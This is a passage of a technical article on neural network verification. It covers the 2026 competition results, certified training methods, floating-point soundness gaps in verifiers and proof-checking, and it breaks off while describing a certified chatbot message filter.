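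Suppose simple bounds certify 400 of 1,000 images, an attack succeeds on another 350, and the benchmark keeps only the remaining 250. A verifier that solves 60% of those would leave 100 undecided, or 10% of the original images. The 61.5% for the vision transformers is likewise a solve rate on a filtered benchmark, not their certified accuracy or the share of ordinary test images that α,β-CROWN can handle.

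Filtering also makes it harder to interpret comparisons between tools. SuperSimple proved none of the CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet properties, which is unsurprising because the designers had removed the images that its kind of bound could certify. On a benchmark of malware classifiers without such a filter, it solved 149 of 150 instances, one fewer than α,β-CROWN. Across the regular track, SuperSimple proved 544 properties and the winner proved 1,982. Splitting probably accounts for much of this difference, but SuperSimple also returned no results on several benchmarks.

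On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, typically in about one second each, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. The 77 it missed account for 38.5 of the 56 points by which α,β-CROWN fell short of the maximum. ACT may have a much better method for these networks, but its score isn't enough to establish that. The organizers penalize a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, and the benchmark's designers had removed every image with a known counterexample. The designers warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers.

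### What it means for a verifier to scale

VGG-16 has 138 million parameters and takes images with 150,528 pixel values. The 18 properties in the competition cover changes ranging from a single pixel to every pixel. α,β-CROWN proved all 18, Vibecheck proved 16, and no other tool proved more than 15. α,β-CROWN took 9 to 27 seconds for each of the first 15 properties and about 18 minutes for each of the last three.

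These results show that the bounds can be computed for a very large network, but not that the network is robust to changes of a useful size. Ladner and colleagues do not give the size of the pixel changes, and 18 properties are too few to estimate certified accuracy.

The two vision transformers have about 2,000 times fewer parameters than VGG-16, but α,β-CROWN failed to solve more than a third of their instances. Their designers had already simplified them considerably. They have two and three layers, each with three attention heads, and use batch normalization instead of the usual layer normalization. They classify CIFAR-10 images with 59.78% and 62.21% accuracy. The perturbation set allows each pixel value to change by up to ε = 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image.

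The number of parameters mainly determines how long each bound takes to compute, while the number of bounds depends on how many neurons are unstable and how loose their relaxations are. Most neurons in a large network may stay stable if only one pixel can change, but even a small network may have many unstable neurons if every pixel can change.

Transformers add another difficulty because their attention layers multiply activations together and use the softmax function, which contains exponentials. A split at zero turns a ReLU into two straight lines, but no finite number of splits makes a curve exactly linear. α,β-CROWN can tighten the relaxation of a curved function by splitting its input range, but the argument that branch and bound ends once it has split every neuron applies only to ReLUs and other piecewise-linear functions.

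### Proofs about whole regions

ACAS Xu is a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has five inputs describing the state of the aircraft, 300 ReLUs in six layers, and five outputs, one for each possible advisory. The system gives the advisory with the lowest output. There are ten properties to prove, each limiting a network's outputs throughout a region of possible states. A proof covers every state in the region, including states that never appeared in the training data, and the region doesn't need to be centred on a test example.

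The competition checks four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 instances. When Katz and colleagues first studied these networks, verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs did not finish. In 2026 the limit was 116 seconds per instance, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved all 186. It proved 139, many of them in about two seconds, and found counterexamples for the other 47. Vibecheck and PyRAT also solved every instance.

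A network with only five inputs is easier to verify because a verifier can split the input ranges instead of the neurons. Each smaller box gives tighter limits for every neuron, which shrinks all the triangles at once. In the toy network, cutting the square in half at x2 = 0 raises the linear-programming bound from −0.5 to about −0.17. Cutting each half again, at x2 = −0.5 and x2 = 0.5, gives bounds of 0.2 for the two inner strips and 0.1 for the two outer ones. This also proves that the network is robust, but takes four pieces instead of three.

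Other benchmarks test guarantees over the whole range of states in which a controller is meant to operate. One contains networks meant to serve as proof that a controlled system never leaves its safe states. Such a network is valid only if it satisfies its conditions at every state within fixed limits. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 instances, proving six and refuting six. These systems have only two to six state variables, so halving the range of each variable once gives at most 64 boxes. Doing the same for the pixel values of a VGG-16 image would give 2^150,528 boxes.

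## Training networks to be easy to certify

Splitting a problem into cases tightens a loose bound, but for image classifiers it often takes too much computation. Certified training instead changes the network, searching for weights that make even a quickly computed bound positive. Wong and Kolter trained some of their networks this way.

### Minimizing an upper bound

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss, a number that is small when the network is right by a wide margin. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy,

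ln(1 + e^(−m1) + e^(−m2) + …),

where m1, m2 and so on are the margins over the rival classes. For a robust network, we would like to minimize the worst-case loss, which is the highest loss that any input in the perturbation set produces. Computing it exactly is as hard as verification, but we can enclose it from both sides:

loss at an attacked input ≤ worst-case loss ≤ loss computed from lower bounds on the margins.

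Adversarial training minimizes the left side, while certified training, in its original form, minimizes the right side, called the verified loss. For the toy network with inputs between −1 and 1, the worst-case loss is 0.47, and the verified loss is 0.97 with the linear program and 1.70 with interval bounds.

The verified loss can fall because the network becomes more robust or because the bound becomes tighter. To see the difference, give x2 a weight w between 0 and 1 in the toy network:

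margin = 2.5 − ReLU(x1 + w·x2) − ReLU(x1 − w·x2).

The true minimum is 0.5 for every such w, but the interval bound is 0.5 − 2w, so training on interval bounds pushes w towards 0. Interval bounds certify the network once w is below 0.25, and they are exact at w = 0. But at w = 0 the network ignores x2, which could not have changed this prediction and might have helped to classify other inputs. The linear program's bound is 0.5 − w, so training on it pushes w down only half as hard.

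The same pressure acts on every layer. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the rule for a linear layer with weights W and offset b, under which a box with centre μ and radius r becomes a box with centre Wμ + b and radius |W|r. Because the rule takes absolute values, large positive and negative weights widen the box even if their effects would cancel in the real network.

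At the start of training, the boxes can be so wide that the loss is of little use for training. Interval-bound training therefore raises ε gradually from 0 to its target. The original version also began with the ordinary loss and shifted to the verified loss, and this phase took hundreds of passes through the data. Better starting weights and added normalization layers later shortened it considerably.

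### Mixing an attack with a bound

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, reduce the pressure on the weights with a simple mixture called MTL-IBP:

loss = (1 − α) × loss at an attacked input + α × verified loss from interval bounds.

Setting α = 0 gives adversarial training, and α = 1 gives interval-bound training. In the toy example, the worst-case input has the same margin for every w between 0 and 1, so the attack term doesn't push on w. With α = 0.1, the total push on w is a tenth of what it would be with interval bounds alone, and w can stay nonzero if x2 is useful elsewhere. SABR, an earlier method, reduces the push by computing interval bounds only on a small box around an attacked input.

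Both losses are substitutes for the worst-case loss, and neither is guaranteed to be an upper bound on it. A sound verifier checks the finished network separately, so a poor training loss can make the network hard to certify but cannot produce a false certificate.

De Palma and colleagues found that an α whose loss was closer to the true worst-case loss did not necessarily give a better network.

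### Tighter relaxations often train worse networks

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) show in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* that training with a tighter relaxation often hurts, although it should help if looseness removes useful features. They trained the same small convolutional network on MNIST with each of five relaxations, then certified it at ε = 0.3 using the same relaxation as in training. To measure tightness, they computed the area under the curve of certified accuracy against ε for a network with ordinary training, so a higher number means a tighter relaxation.

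| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

HBox uses interval bounds only for unstable ReLUs and treats everything else exactly. CROWN-IBP (R) uses interval bounds for the hidden neurons and CROWN for the output. Interval bounds performed best in five of six combinations of dataset and network.

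HBox is always at least as tight as interval bounds, so it certifies every image that interval bounds certify on the same network. With a perfect optimizer, training with hBox could therefore never do worse than training with interval bounds. Its worse results in practice must come from the search for good weights, and Jovanović and colleagues trace them to two properties of the loss.

The first is discontinuity. For example, a network with a single weight w might output ReLU(x + w) + 1 for x between −1 and 1, and be trained to raise the lower bound on this output. For w between −1 and 1, the true minimum is 1, and interval bounds give exactly 1. The slope of CROWN's lower line switches from 0 to 1 at w = 0, so CROWN's bound is 1 for w up to 0 but w for w just above 0. A step from −0.01 to 0.01 thus lowers the bound from 1 to 0.01, although the network hardly changes. The gradient does not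 reflect this drop. Once w is above 0, following the gradient increases w further, away from the values at or below 0 where the bound is 1.

The second property, sensitivity, is how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. When the weights of the first layer move along a straight line, interval bounds change piecewise linearly. In DeepZ and CROWN, the upper line has slope u/(u − l), a fraction whose numerator and denominator both depend on the weights, and later layers combine many such fractions. With two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, the result can be a ratio of polynomials whose degree could in theory reach 60,000. Functions of this kind can have many local optima where training gets stuck.

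HBox is discontinuous but not sensitive, DeepZ is sensitive but not discontinuous, and CROWN is both. All three trained worse networks than interval bounds, but the five relaxations differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate a cause. To test discontinuity more directly, Jovanović and colleagues added jumps to interval bounds. They widened every interval before each ReLU, either by a fixed amount or by a smaller amount that jumped as the weights changed, so the version with jumps was always tighter. When the fixed amount was 1, the continuous version reached 80.0% certified accuracy on MNIST. The version with jumps reached 81.8% when there were few jumps but only 57.0% when there were very many, with large differences between runs. Discontinuities can therefore badly harm training when they are frequent, though a few do little harm.

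### Smoothing the loss

In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) try to fix the loss instead of the relaxation. They replace its value at the current weights with its average over small random changes to those weights. They prove that this average is continuous and has gradients everywhere, even if the original loss is discontinuous.

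Their first method estimates the gradient of the average by comparing losses at pairs of randomly shifted weights. These are the certified accuracies for a small convolutional network, this time with a complete verifier for every network:

| Training | Relaxation | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradients | Interval | 91.23% | 77.23% | 37.69% | 25.72% |
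| Ordinary gradients | CROWN | 90.04% | 66.69% | 36.72% | 22.97% |
| Smoothed loss | Interval | 87.02% | 74.00% | 34.09% | 21.75% |
| Smoothed loss | CROWN | 91.53% | 74.28% | 38.95% | 22.19% |

With the smoothed loss, CROWN beats interval bounds in all four columns, which supports the explanation of the paradox. But at the larger radii, interval bounds with ordinary gradients are still best. Training with the smoothed loss is also slow, and its gradient estimates cover only a few of the directions in which the weights can move.

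A second method averages the gradients at two randomly shifted sets of weights and is up to 40 times faster. On a CIFAR-10 network with 1.25 million parameters, at ε = 2/255, it reached 59.34% certified accuracy with CROWN, compared with 56.36% for MTL-IBP. Standard accuracy (the share of unperturbed images classified correctly) was also higher. It's unclear why this works, because averaging gradients doesn't account for jumps in the bound. In the one-weight example, with random changes of standard deviation 0.1, the smoothed bound has a slope of about −3.5 at w = 0, but the average gradient there is +0.5, which has the wrong sign. The gains probably come from something other than removing discontinuities, such as averaging out small local optima. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and leave open whether other factors contribute to the paradox.

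One group of researchers lacked the computing resources to run CROWN on CNN7, the larger architecture that most comparisons use. Interval bounds therefore remain the usual choice for training, while verifiers tend to use tighter bounds, as *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) also reports.

### How much of the progress was tuning

Researchers often compared a new method with published results for older ones, which came from different verifiers and less careful tuning. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) retrained CNN7 networks with the main methods, using the same verifier and a systematic search for good settings. They also fixed errors in how earlier code handled normalization layers.

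At small radii, MTL-IBP kept most of its lead over interval-bound training. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, its certified accuracy rose from 63.24% in the literature to 64.41%, while interval-bound training rose from 52.85% to 55.99%. At 8/255, the two methods had nearly the same certified accuracy, 35.41% for MTL-IBP and 35.28% for interval-bound training, but MTL-IBP had higher standard accuracy, 54.28% against 48.51%.

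Reporting only one standard accuracy and one certified accuracy per method can mislead, because every method can trade standard accuracy for certified accuracy. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) therefore searched for the full range of best trade-offs, with 300 trials for each method on each benchmark. Older methods improved again, partly because the search included the gradual shift from the ordinary loss to the verified one, which later work had dropped. At radius 8/255, each of the four methods they compared achieved some of the best trade-offs, and they conclude that progress at large radii has stalled.

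They also tested the common practice of choosing settings on the test images. Choosing settings on separate images instead always gave worse trade-offs, so published accuracies in this field are probably somewhat too high.

### Accuracy in 2026

For the 2026 verification competition, Konstantin Kaulen supplied six networks trained with MTL-IBP and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues report these results:

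| Dataset and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | CNN7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

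Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 timed out. At 2/255, the timeouts make it impossible to tell which network is more robust, because the true robust accuracy of CNN7 lies between 66.04% and 72.62%, and that of the wide version between 60.28% and 74.61%.

Long time limits also increase the computation that research requires. Kaulen and colleagues found that cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds on CIFAR-10 left the set of best trade-offs unchanged. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the shorter limit reduced total verification time from 1,311 hours to 208.

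Mao and colleagues' figures for the same basic architecture show what these networks give up. In the next table, the adversarial training method is EDAC, and "robust" means accuracy under a strong attack for adversarial training and certified accuracy for certified training:

| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, standard accuracy | 91.27% | 91.27% | 47.96% |
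| Adversarial, standard / robust | 89.18% / 72.42% | 78.95% / 42.48% | 46.79% / 33.16% |
| Certified (2026), standard / robust | 83.54% / 66.04% | 57.19% / 35.49% | 41.21% / 27.81% |

Larger uncertified networks do even better, so the gap to the best available classifiers is wider than the table shows. The adversarially trained networks have almost no certificates. The verifier spent up to 1,000 seconds on each of the first ten images and certified none of them.

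### Where the accuracy goes

Part of the loss in accuracy comes from training for robustness, even without certification. At a perturbation radius of 8/255, adversarial training, which provides no certificate, lowers standard accuracy by 12 percentage points, and certified training lowers it by another 22.

Loose relaxations do the most harm during training. In the final check at 8/255, only about 1% of the images timed out, so a better verifier could certify few more. Balauca and colleagues' results suggest that tighter bounds in training recover two or three percentage points on medium-sized networks at small radii. There may also be a more fundamental limit, since Baader and colleagues proved that no network can represent certain simple functions and have exact triangle bounds, although a certificate requires only positive bounds.

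The toy network showed how interval bounds can remove a useful feature by pushing its weight towards 0. Mao and colleagues measured this pressure by comparing interval bounds with the best possible bounds on a local linear approximation of each network. At small radii, the networks with the highest certified accuracy had the loosest interval bounds, which is consistent with too much pressure being harmful. At large radii, they found no clear pattern, and relaxing the pressure carelessly could lower certified accuracy. The number of inactive neurons is a less consistent sign of harm. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, MTL-IBP left more neurons inactive than interval-bound training did but still got better results.

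Limited capacity lowers the certified accuracy of small networks. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP certified 53.81% of images with 281,000 parameters, 56.36% with 1.25 million and 64.41% with CNN7's 17.2 million. Making networks larger than CNN7 has helped less. The wide networks in the 2026 benchmark gained 0.5 to 1.8 percentage points of standard accuracy, and their certified accuracy fell slightly at 8/255.

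A more pessimistic explanation is that the classes overlap, so no classifier could do much better. Suppose inputs between 0 and 1 belong to one class and inputs between 1 and 2 to another, all equally likely. A threshold at 1 classifies everything correctly. But if an attacker can move inputs by up to 0.1, those between 0.9 and 1.1 can cross the threshold, so robust accuracy is at most 90%. If the classes already overlap, even the best possible classifier makes some errors without an attacker, and its error rate is called the Bayes error.

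Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, extend the idea to robustness by spreading each input's probability over its perturbation set, which makes the classes overlap more. They estimate that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 cannot exceed 67.49%, and compare this with the 62.84% that certified training had reached at ε = 2/255 by 2023. The 66.04% from 2026 is close to their estimated limit.

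There are two reasons to doubt that the limit is so low. First, EDAC has 72.42% accuracy under attack, so if the estimate is right, about 5% of the test images must have adversarial examples that a strong attack missed. This is possible, because accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on robust accuracy. Second, ordinary training reaches 91.27%, so ambiguous labels alone can explain at most about 9 percentage points of unavoidable error. The rest would have to come from images of different classes whose perturbation sets overlap. At 2/255, no pixel value in two such images differs by more than 4/255, so they would look almost identical. It seems implausible that such pairs are common enough to account for the remaining error.

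Some images seem harder to certify for every method. Mao and colleagues compared six certified networks on MNIST at ε = 0.3 and found that the verifier could not certify 452 of the 10,000 test images for any of them. If the failures were independent, the expected number would be zero. Overlapping classes could explain this, as could the architecture and interval bounds that the networks share.

### Certifying an averaged classifier instead

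Randomized smoothing avoids convex relaxations by certifying a classifier built from an ordinary network instead of the network itself. This classifier adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the network on each and returns the most common prediction. A small change to the input only slightly changes how likely each noisy copy is, so a class with a large enough majority is certain to keep its majority.

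In practice, a program must estimate the majority from a finite sample, so the certificate holds with high probability rather than with certainty. It also covers only the averaged classifier, not a single run of the network. Jovanović and colleagues note that the method scales better than convex relaxations, but that the extra computation for each prediction makes it unsuitable for some applications. With Gaussian noise, the usual choice, the certificate covers changes up to a given overall Euclidean size rather than up to a given size at each pixel, so its certified accuracies are not directly comparable with those in the tables above.

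## Certificates for exact arithmetic and networks run in floating point

Certified training makes robustness proofs easier to find, but most of these proofs apply to a network that computes with exact real numbers, while the deployed network rounds at almost every step.

### How the order of a sum changes its value

Floating-point numbers have a fixed number of significant binary digits: 53 in double precision and 24 in single precision. Double precision can represent every whole number up to 2^53, but just above that only the even ones. A computer therefore rounds 2^53 + 1 to 2^53, so that

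(2^53 + 1) − 2^53 = 0, but (2^53 − 2^53) + 1 = 1.

Every neuron adds up many products, and in floating point the order of the additions can change the result. That order depends on the processor, the software library and even the number of inputs processed together. On parallel hardware it can change from one run to the next.

Rounding differences are usually tiny. The toy network with inputs between −1 and 1 has a minimum margin of 0.5, and single precision changes its margin by less than a millionth, so rounding can't change the result of verification. Other properties have no margin to absorb rounding errors. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of SoftSign, an activation function that never decreases as its input grows. The 32-bit version sometimes decreases, so a correct proof of this property for the exact function would not hold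 for the program.

### Rounding in the verifier, rounding in the network, and bugs

A verifier also rounds its calculations. If the true minimum margin is slightly negative but rounding errors push the verifier's lower bound above zero, the verifier certifies a network that is not robust. It can avoid this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, or by calculating with exact fractions. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports that many leading verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT, are built on the assumption that their own calculations are exact.

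Even a verifier with perfect arithmetic can bound a different function from the one the deployed network computes, because the network also rounds. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls this the implementation gap.

Bugs can produce false certificates without any rounding. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, describe a popular verifier that mishandled properties containing "or" and so certified networks that were not robust. Its developers have since fixed the error. *SoundnessBench* exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. (A mistake in the mathematics, like the false inequality in LipSDP, is a separate problem that careful programming would not fix.)

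### A correct bound on the wrong function

Szász and colleagues proved that a verifier can correctly bound a network's output in exact arithmetic without bounding the output of the deployed network. Suppose a verifier uses interval bounds with careful rounding and calculates the sum above as 2^53 − 2^53 + 1, in that order. No step needs rounding, so its interval contains only 1. A deployed program that adds the 1 before subtracting outputs 0, which lies outside the interval. If the verifier had used the program's order, careful rounding would have given an interval from 0 to 2, which contains both results.

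Computing with exact fractions doesn't help, because it also gives 1. Sorting the numbers by size before adding them doesn't help either, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order with the lowest result is NP-hard. CROWN, DeepPoly and DeepZ have the same problem, because they reduce to interval arithmetic or something close to it when they add up constants.

Every verifier they tested missed some behaviour that depended on the deployment environment. They built the networks to have such behaviour, so the results are evidence about what a malicious supplier could hide, not about how often ordinary networks fail.

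### Ordinary networks

Murray looked for such failures in three image classifiers that nobody had tampered with. The certificates came from *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, whose program calculates a Lipschitz bound in exact fractions. Murray first searched for any false certificate at all, allowing inputs right next to the decision boundary. The search found some for every network, at these radii:

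| Format of the running network | Radii of the false certificates found |
|---|---|
| Half precision (16 bits) | 0.0004 to 0.009 |
| Single precision (32 bits) | 0.00000004 to 0.000002 |
| Double precision (64 bits) | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The standard radii for these networks are between 0.141 and 0.3. At those radii, Murray ran a PGD attack around every certified test image, looking for an image with ordinary 8-bit pixel values that the single-precision network would classify differently. The attack found none. It could have missed some, but there is good reason to expect none, because rounding errors can refute a certificate only if they exceed both the slack with which the image passed the check and the looseness of the Lipschitz bound. Looseness normally reduces the number of images that can be certified, but here it also gives some protection against rounding. Complete verifiers lack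 that protection, and earlier researchers obtained false certificates from them using inputs almost exactly ε from the decision boundary.

The protection also depends on the weights. Murray altered the networks to magnify rounding errors while leaving their real-valued behaviour almost unchanged. The altered MNIST network was 98.33% accurate, down from 98.40%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at the standard radius. The attack refuted 24 of those certificates. For the altered CIFAR-10 network, it refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%. A certifier that models only real arithmetic cannot distinguish these networks from the originals. Rounding is probably a minor concern at standard radii for someone who trained the network and runs it in single precision. It matters much more if the weights come from a stranger or the network runs in half precision.

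### What counts as a counterexample

Rounding also makes it harder to judge whether a counterexample is valid. Until 2026, the neural network verification competition accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints within a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that a property can be true as written but false once the constraints are relaxed in this way. The competition could then count one tool as correct for proving the property and another as correct for refuting it.

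For example, suppose the toy network's inputs range from −1.24999 to 1.24999. The minimum margin is 0.00002, so the network is robust. With a tolerance of 0.0001 on the inputs, a tool could still submit (1.25009, 0) as a counterexample, because the margin there is −0.00018.

Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must satisfy its constraints exactly. The organizers then run the network on it in a fixed software environment and check the output. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the organizers can't use its counterexample to penalize another tool's proof. In the example, a tool that submits (1.24999, 0) would therefore get full points for claiming to refute a true property, and a tool that proves the property would also get its points. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. The fixed environment makes borderline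 verdicts reproducible, but it computes in floating point, so another environment might give a different verdict.

### Tests with known answers

Most benchmarks have no known answers, so a false proof can go undetected. Two of the 2026 benchmarks address this. One consists of networks built from 3-SAT formulas, half of which have a solution. The other is a new version of *SoundnessBench*, with 60 instances.

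*SoundnessBench* plants a counterexample by training a network to misclassify one chosen input by a small margin and to resist attacks everywhere else. It keeps the instance only if strong attacks fail to find a counterexample. On two networks it examined, the planted inputs were on average less than 0.001 from the decision boundary.

Troxell and colleagues instead construct networks that are robust by design but hard to verify. One construction uses the difference ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c), which is never negative when b is larger than c. With s between −1 and 1, b = 0.1 and c = 0, interval bounds allow values as low as −1. Summing many such differences and adding a small positive constant gives a margin that is always positive, but for which a loose relaxation gives a negative lower bound. α,β-CROWN proved 36 of 46 such instances within ten minutes each.

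Across all their constructions, several verifiers declared some robust networks non-robust, mostly because of numerical tolerances. This happened, for instance, when ε was 99.9% of the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example. They found the bug with "or" only when they set ε above the exact distance, because a test set of robust networks can't reveal a false certificate.

### Wrong answers in 2026

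Ladner and colleagues report how many results in the regular track were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample:

| Tool | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

Agate is an unfinished tool by a single developer. A late bug corrupted the counterexamples it wrote out, and the organizers accepted none of them. NeuralSAT and nnenum are established tools. The small text classifiers account for 86 of NeuralSAT's 94 errors and 54 of nnenum's 58. NeuralSAT's other eight errors and α,β-CROWN's only error were on *SoundnessBench*.

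These counts combine false proofs, which could lead someone to trust an unsafe network, with invalid counterexamples, which mainly waste time. The competition's tables don't separate the two, so the 94 errors may not all be false proofs.

A low penalty count is not strong evidence of soundness either. SobolBox samples a network's outputs, searches for their extremes and reports a proof if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these verdicts as unsound. It still got credit for 204 proofs and received only two penalties, because most of the properties it reported as proved were true. ACT made ten errors on other benchmarks, which is another reason to treat its reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer instances with caution.

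### Adding the rounding error to the certificate

The most direct remedy is to bound the deployed network's rounding error and subtract it from the margin. Murray does this for Lipschitz certificates. The deployed network has no useful Lipschitz constant of its own, because rounding can move its output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray therefore keeps the constant L of the real-valued network and moves between the two functions:

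1. Start with the deployed network's margin at the input x.
2. Subtract a bound E1 on the rounding error at x. This gives a lower bound on the real-valued margin at x.
3. Subtract Lε, the most that the real-valued margin can fall within distance ε.
4. Subtract a bound E2 on the rounding error anywhere within ε. This gives a lower bound on the deployed margin throughout the perturbation set.

If the result is positive, the certificate holds for the deployed network. The error bounds grow layer by layer because each layer amplifies the error it receives and adds new rounding error. The bounds hold for any order of addition. The method also checks that no number becomes too large for the floating-point format.

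The extra subtraction costs certificates. This table gives the certified accuracy of Murray's six networks in single precision. In the last column, Murray also ran each network in double precision, to measure its rounding errors and activations instead of assuming the worst:

| Network | Ignoring the network's rounding | Worst-case rounding bounds | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
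| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| EMNIST, 62 characters | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| EMNIST, 47 characters | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |

The share of images certified, whether or not the network classifies them correctly, falls only slightly except on CIFAR-10, where it falls by 27 percentage points. The drop is larger there because CIFAR-10 images have many more pixel values, which makes the inputs, and so the possible rounding errors, large compared with ε. Network size doesn't explain the difference, since the 62-character network has the same architecture.

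Each check takes a few milliseconds. ERAN, an older verifier that also accounts for floating-point execution, loses much more certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, dropping from 41.26% to 3.00%, even though Murray counted its rounding errors generously. Murray's method certifies nothing in half precision, and its theory doesn't cover activation functions that round, such as sigmoid, or specialized hardware operations that depart from the standard rules.

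### Controlling the arithmetic

Another approach is to run the deployed network in fixed-point arithmetic, which is more predictable. It stores every number as a whole multiple of some small unit, so sums need no rounding and the order of addition doesn't matter as long as the sums stay within range. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a promising way to get certificates that hold in deployment. However, the coarser fixed-point network may be less accurate, and the certificate has to be about that network instead of the original.

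Developers can also keep floating point and fix the order of every operation. Interval bounds then cover the deployed output if the verifier follows the same order, precision and rounding rules. But the certificate applies only to that environment, and a new graphics card or library version could invalidate it. *TAO* (2025) notes that software libraries with reproducible results are also considerably slower and require considerable engineering work.

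A verifier could instead analyse the program code, including its rounding. General tools for checking software can do this in principle, but Murray reports that they solve few instances of a benchmark whose largest network has 170,000 parameters.

### Verified certifiers and checkable proofs

Developers can rule out bugs in a certifier by proving its code correct. The formally verified certifier that Murray tested is small enough for this, because it calculates Lipschitz bounds once and then makes a simple comparison for each output. Its developers proved the code correct with Dafny, a tool for verifying programs. Calculating the bounds with exact fractions took tens of hours for the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network. Murray's version uses double precision and tracks the error, and it takes about 20 seconds for the whole network. However, Murray proved only the theory in a proof assistant,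 and the program that runs the checks is unverified Python.

Verifying a large verifier directly is unlikely to work, and *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) considers it close to infeasible for a mature one. Instead, the verifier can write out its proof for a much simpler program to check. Users then have to trust only the checker.

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced this method for verifiers that combine linear programming with splitting. The proof is a tree that repeats the verifier's splits, and each final piece comes with multipliers that combine its constraints into a contradiction. In the toy network, for example, the margin is 2.5 − 2x1 on the piece where both ReLUs are active. Assuming that 2.5 − 2x1 ≤ 0 and adding twice the constraint x1 − 1 ≤ 0 gives 0.5 ≤ 0, which is false, so the margin is positive there. The checker only has to confirm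 that the pieces cover every case and that the sums are right. If a rounding error led the verifier to a wrong result, a sum fails the check and the user gets a warning.

The checker can do its arithmetic in exact fractions, as *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes a checker that uses exact arithmetic and whose code can be formally verified. That checker offers several modes because the most reliable checks are also the slowest.

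The main drawback is the size of the proofs. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that a proof grows with the number of splits and may need a lot of memory even for a small network. Better engineering probably can't remove this problem entirely, because if every true property had a short proof that a program could check quickly, NP would equal coNP, which most computer scientists doubt. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

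A checked proof rules out errors caused by rounding or bugs in the verifier, but it applies to the network in exact real arithmetic unless it also models the arithmetic used in deployment. *TorchLean* (2026) narrows the gap between the proved and deployed networks by using a single definition in the proof assistant Lean both to run a network and to prove things about it. However, the fast routines for heavy computation remain outside the verified code.

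## A certified safety filter for chatbot messages

A certificate covers the numbers that enter a network. A text classifier gets those numbers from another network that turns each message into a vector, so a proof about vectors is only indirectly a proof about messages. The safeNLP benchmark shows what can go wrong in that step. It consists of the small text classifiers from the verification competition, which are designed to screen messages before a chatbot answers them. One recognizes questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, because EU legislation requires chatbots to disclose this when asked. The other recognizes medical queries, so that the chatbot doesn't give harmful advice.

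### From a message to a box

Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) describe the method behind the benchmark in *NLP Verification*:

1. Take a sentence such as "Are you a robot?" and generate rewordings. Simple rules add typing errors or drop, repeat and reorder words, and a language model called Vicuna rephrases the whole sentence.
2. Use Sentence-BERT, a language model trained to place sentences with similar meanings close together, to turn each version into a vector of 30 numbers.
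3. Draw the smallest box that contains all these vectors, by recording the lowest and highest value of each number.
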